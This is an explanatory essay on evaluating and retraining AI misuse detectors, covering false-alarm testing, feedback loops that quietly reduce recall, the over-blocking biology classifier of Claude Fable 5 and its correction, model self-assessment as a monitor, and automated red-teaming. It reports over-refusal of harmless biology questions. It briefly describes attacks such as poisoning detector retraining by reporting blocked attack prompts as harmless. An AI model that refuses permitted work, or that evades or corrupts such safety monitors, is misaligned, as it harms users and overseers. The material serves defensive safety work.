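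### Checks before release

A detector can have a good overall score and still fail on particular kinds of prompt or user, so the developer should test it separately on hard negatives, different languages, different groups of users and real traffic. For each test, the developer should report misses and false alarms separately, at the threshold the operator will use.

The *hard negatives* should include harmless prompts that mention each major category of harm. A small set can reveal a serious problem, but it can't show that false alarms are rare. If a detector flags none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with similar confidence, the developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms. The prompts should also vary in how many alarming words they contain.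 NotInject is a set of harmless prompts with words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian became more cautious on NotInject as the number of such words increased.

The developer should test every language the service supports with both harmful and harmless prompts. On the multilingual test RTP-LX, WildGuard's F1 is 93.9% in English but 17.3% in Arabic, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. A developer who tested the smaller version of HaloGuard only on harmful prompts would conclude that it worked better in Indic languages, where it misses 5.8% of them, than in English, where it misses 9.5%. But it also flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 4.3% in English. The English figures come from different test sets, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap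 in harmless prompts flagged.

An average can also hide differences between *groups of users*. Suppose nurses send 2% of a service's prompts, and the detector flags 20% of their harmless prompts but only about 0.6% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate would still be only about 1%. The developer should therefore test the detector on prompts from people whose work or identity involves words that often appear in harmful requests, such as security researchers and members of groups targeted by hate speech. If the service doesn't know who its users are, volunteers from these groups can supply typical prompts.

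The last check uses a *random sample of real traffic*. If the service already exists, the developer can run the detector on its traffic for a while without blocking anything. People then label the prompts it flags, which gives the detector's precision. In the earlier example, that means labelling 1,094 prompts.

Recall is much harder to measure this way. The other 98,906 prompts contain only five harmful ones, and a random sample of 5,000 has about a 23% chance of including any of them. Labelling more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold makes borderline misses easier to find, but the developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling when calculating recall. Testing the detector on known harmful prompts can show how well it handles harms the developer has thought of. Neither method is likely to find an unexpected kind of harmful prompt that scores far below the threshold,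 so the developer has to keep looking for misses after release.

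## Correcting a detector in use

Once a detector is in service, its developer can use its mistakes to improve it. The work forms a loop:

1. Collect reviewers' decisions and users' complaints, along with the prompts, the scores and the version of the rules in force.
2. Find the cause of each kind of mistake.
3. Change whatever caused it, and retrain if necessary.
4. Release the new version only if recall holds and the false positive rate stays within a set limit.

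### Finding the cause

Suppose a user complains that the detector blocked "Which household chemicals must not be mixed?" The developer could add the prompt to the training set, labeled "safe", but that would help only if the training data caused the error.

| Cause | What the developer would find | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The content policy forbids the question or doesn't mention safety information | Rewrite the rule and relabel the prompts it affects |
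| Labels | The rule allows the question, but similar training prompts have the label "harmful" | Correct those labels |
| Missing data | The training set has few safety questions about chemicals | Add some, together with similar harmful prompts |
| Threshold | The score is just above the threshold, like those of many harmless prompts on other subjects | Move the threshold, without retraining |

It makes sense to check the rule first, because nobody can tell whether a label is wrong while the rule is ambiguous. A developer who skips this step may create a training set that contradicts the content policy.

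### The biology classifier of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its detectors stopped many harmless requests and sent them to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the announcement, although the model soon answered it normally. Many researchers noticed the same problem with innocuous biology questions, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico. Developers also complained, and the founder of one routing company told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

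*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Tech Jack Solutions cites Anthropic's launch figure of fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible, because if most fallbacks occurred in the small share of sessions about biology, a biologist could run into them constantly while most users never saw one.

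The over-blocking was mostly deliberate. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use the model for other subjects while the company refined the classifier. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In its account of the safeguards, Anthropic explains that it also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its other models.

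On August 7, Anthropic announced a correction to the classifier. It had rewritten the biology rules to describe permitted uses in detail, using feedback from experts inside and outside the company. It then developed new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic doesn't mention asking the experts to label or compare prompts. Because the rules and the data changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

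### What the 85% measures

Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. That figure counts all fallbacks, including those on harmful requests, so it isn't a false positive rate. The invented numbers below describe two very different classifiers that would both produce this reduction.

| | Benign requests blocked | Harmful or dual-use requests blocked | All fallbacks |
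|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| More precise classifier | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Looser classifier | 135 | 15 | 150 |

The more precise classifier still catches everything it should, while the looser one misses 85 of the 100 harmful or dual-use requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which suggests the first outcome. But it doesn't report recall, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more requests the update caused the classifier to miss.

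Press accounts changed the meaning of the 85% figure slightly. Punto Informatico wrote that the classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless queries. In the table, the looser classifier blocks 85% fewer and the more precise one blocks 94% fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, which is closer to what Anthropic measured.

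Changing the rules can also reduce false positives without making the detector better at applying rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the September release produces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities. They still may not ask it to develop ways to exploit them.

After the August update, Fable 5 could help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it gave healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers these subjects dual-use. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so if the detector misses a harmful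 request, an attacker could get help that isn't available elsewhere.

Better training data can't fully solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same prompt. Anthropic is instead setting up access programmes that verify who the user is and apply more permissive safeguards to life-science professionals.

### What happens if people review only flagged prompts

Biologists could tell Anthropic about false alarms because they saw the fallbacks. Missed harmful prompts produce few complaints, since a person who gets help with something harmful has no reason to report it. Reviewers who see only flagged prompts can correct false alarms but not misses, because the prompts that the detector labeled "safe" never reach them.

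In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users check and challenge chatbots' answers, one person read 200 conversations that a classifier had marked as positive for each of two behaviours, and estimated precision at 0.89 and 0.92. According to the study, recall can't be estimated from this kind of sample.

Retraining on such a review can make a detector steadily looser. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a month, of which 400 are harmful. Its detector can't distinguish between prompts of the same kind, so it scores each prompt by the share of similar training prompts that are harmful. It flags scores above 0.10, which suits a developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm.

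| Kind of prompt | Prompts per month | Harmful per month | Similar training prompts | Harmful among them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Disguised | 500 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 98,400 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

At first, the detector flags both explicit and ambiguous prompts. Each month, reviewers overturn the 800 flags on harmless ambiguous prompts, and the developer adds those prompts to the training set as "safe". The score for ambiguous prompts falls to 300 / 1,800 = 0.17 after the first retraining, 300 / 2,600 = 0.12 after the second and 300 / 3,400 = 0.09 after the third. The detector then lets all ambiguous prompts through, including 200 harmful ones a month. Reviewers now see only explicit prompts, all correctly flagged, so they have no sign that the detector is missing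 harmful ones.

If the developer had also added the flags that reviewers upheld, the score for ambiguous prompts would have been 900 / 4,000 = 0.23 after three months, and the detector would still flag them. It would still miss the disguised prompts, because nobody would have reviewed any.

A random sample of unflagged prompts can repair both problems. Suppose that after the third retraining, people label 5,000 of the 99,900 unflagged prompts. On average, the sample contains 50 ambiguous prompts, 10 of them harmful, and 25 disguised prompts, 5 of them harmful. Each sampled prompt represents about 20 in the traffic, so the developer gives it a weight of 20 in training:

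ambiguous: (300 + 10 × 20) / (3,400 + 50 × 20) = 0.11

disguised: (10 + 5 × 20) / (500 + 25 × 20) = 0.11

Both scores are now above the threshold.

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 0.8% | 27% |
| After three months of overturned flags | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| After three months of all reviewed flags | 75% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Overturned flags, then the random sample | 100% | 1.2% | 25% |

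Real detectors make finer distinctions between prompts, so the change would rarely be this abrupt. The repair also depends on which prompts happen to be sampled. If the sample had contained four harmful disguised prompts instead of five, their score would have been 0.09, and the detector would have kept missing them. Combining samples from several months makes this less likely.

Privacy rules can prevent a developer from taking such a sample. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors customers' traffic for misuse. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic can't read the prompts and doesn't train on them. It can learn about false alarms from these reports, but someone with access to the customer's unflagged traffic would have to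 look for misuse that the system missed.

### Self-assessment as a second source of misses

A random sample contains few harmful prompts, so it helps to have another way of finding harmful prompts the detector likely missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) describes a method that Anthropic had been using since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

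On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues say it also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Self-assessment doesn't block anything itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, and it can miss misuse, especially when users try to get around it.

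The 78% is recall measured against another model's labels, which may be wrong. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are really harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. If self-assessment catches 78% of the 900, it catches 702. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 300, so its true recall could be anywhere from 702 / 1,200 = 59% to 1,002 / 1,200 = 84%. If the same classifier decides which conversations are harmless, the false positive rate is unreliable too, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive. People would have to label a sample of the conversations to settle either figure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic itself advises developers to check model graders against human experts.

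Developers can correct a prompt detector by having people review the conversations that self-assessment flagged but the detector passed. The reviewers need to label the prompt separately because the assessment covers the whole conversation. They also need to review a random sample to find harmful prompts that neither method flags.

Deliberate attacks can also reveal errors to correct. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, in a 2026 talk listed by the conference organiser SecWest, describes AI agents that continually invent attacks, disguise them and run them against a live detector. The agents find misses that ordinary tests don't, but they produce so many findings that sorting out the false ones becomes a problem.

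Anthropic compared an automated attack system with human participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding weaknesses. The tests used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other, within 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months. These are Anthropic's own results, and they cover only the subjects of the eight questions.

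### What DynamoGuard calls RLHF

Some companies sell the correction loop as a product. *DynamoGuard’s Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) Guardrail Improvement* (Fozdar, 2025) describes one from Dynamo AI. DynamoGuard logs users' inputs, the model's responses and the detector's verdicts. Users mark verdicts in the log as false positives or false negatives. The people responsible for the content policy decide which corrections to accept, and the company retrains the detector on them.

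Despite the method's name, Fozdar doesn't mention comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. The detector learns from corrected labels that people supply, so the process as described is closer to supervised fine-tuning with human feedback. Users can report misses as well as false alarms, which avoids part of the bias described above, but they have to find the misses in the log first.

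Fozdar reports results from six detectors for finance customers, whose rules prohibited personalised financial advice. The customers supplied more than 300 corrections in the first round and more than 250 in the second. The table shows the reported F1 scores and false positive rates. Fozdar does not report recall or the share of prohibited content in the test data, so the last two columns give the recall that the reported figures would imply for two possible shares.

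| Stage | F1 | False positive rate | Recall if 10% is prohibited | Recall if 50% is prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 81% | 4.04% | 93% | 71% |
| After round 1 | 84% | 1.95% | 85% | 74% |
| After round 2 | 92.5% | 1.50% | 98% | 87% |

If 10% of the test data was prohibited, recall fell by eight points in the first round even though both published figures improved, so a customer should ask for recall separately. Fozdar doesn't say whether the company kept the corrected examples out of the test data. If it didn't, part of the gain may come from testing the detectors on examples they were trained on.

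### False and malicious feedback

A small set of corrections is easy to corrupt. If 300 corrections were split evenly among six detectors, each would receive 50, and ten false corrections would make up a fifth of one detector's new data. Users could make honest mistakes, such as marking a correct refusal as a false alarm. An attacker could also report many blocked attack prompts as harmless so that the next version lets similar ones through. In the random-sample example above, the weighting would make a single wrong label count 20 times.

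The simplest defence is to treat a complaint as a reason to review a prompt, not as its label. Trained annotators can then label the prompt without seeing what the user claimed. The developer can also limit how many complaints it accepts from each account, and train the detector both with and without a suspicious batch to see what the batch changes. The test prompts for that comparison should come from a source that the people giving feedback can't influence.

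Paid reviewers need checks too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers and logging were off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. The reported problem was access to unblocked answers, not false feedback. But a person who could pass that screening to misuse the model could also have given dishonest ratings.

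Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check all roughly 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate tests. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5's recall was high, because people read only exchanges it had flagged.

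### Keeping earlier skills

Retraining a detector to fix one mistake can make it worse at something it already did well. If the developer trains only on new biology examples, the training loss doesn't measure performance on threats or self-harm, so the detector can get worse at both without any sign during training.

The safest remedy is to retrain from the base model on the whole dataset, including the corrections. If that costs too much, the developer can continue training the current version and mix older examples into each update, as Lee and colleagues did with encoded requests. The detector may still lose some skills, especially at recognizing rare harms, for which there are few older examples.

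The final check should measure each category and language separately. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 50 concern self-harm. If the new version catches 38 of the self-harm prompts instead of 48 and otherwise performs the same, overall recall falls by only one point, but recall on self-harm falls from 96% to 76%.

A small change in the number of prompts caught may be due to chance. If the old version catches 950 of the 1,000 prompts and the new one catches 940, the developer should count the prompts on which they differ. Suppose the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed. With 50 differences, chance alone would often produce a gap of about seven (the square root of 50), so a gap of ten is weak evidence of a real decline. Testing on more prompts would help show whether the decline is real.

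The developer should set the limits before seeing the results and compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as the previous one. If the developer compared each version only with the previous one, ten releases that each lose one point of recall could all pass, and recall would fall from 95% to 85%. If a new version fails, the old one can stay in service while the developer looks for the cause again. Meanwhile, the operator can lower the threshold for the category where the detector is missing harmful prompts and accept more false alarms there.
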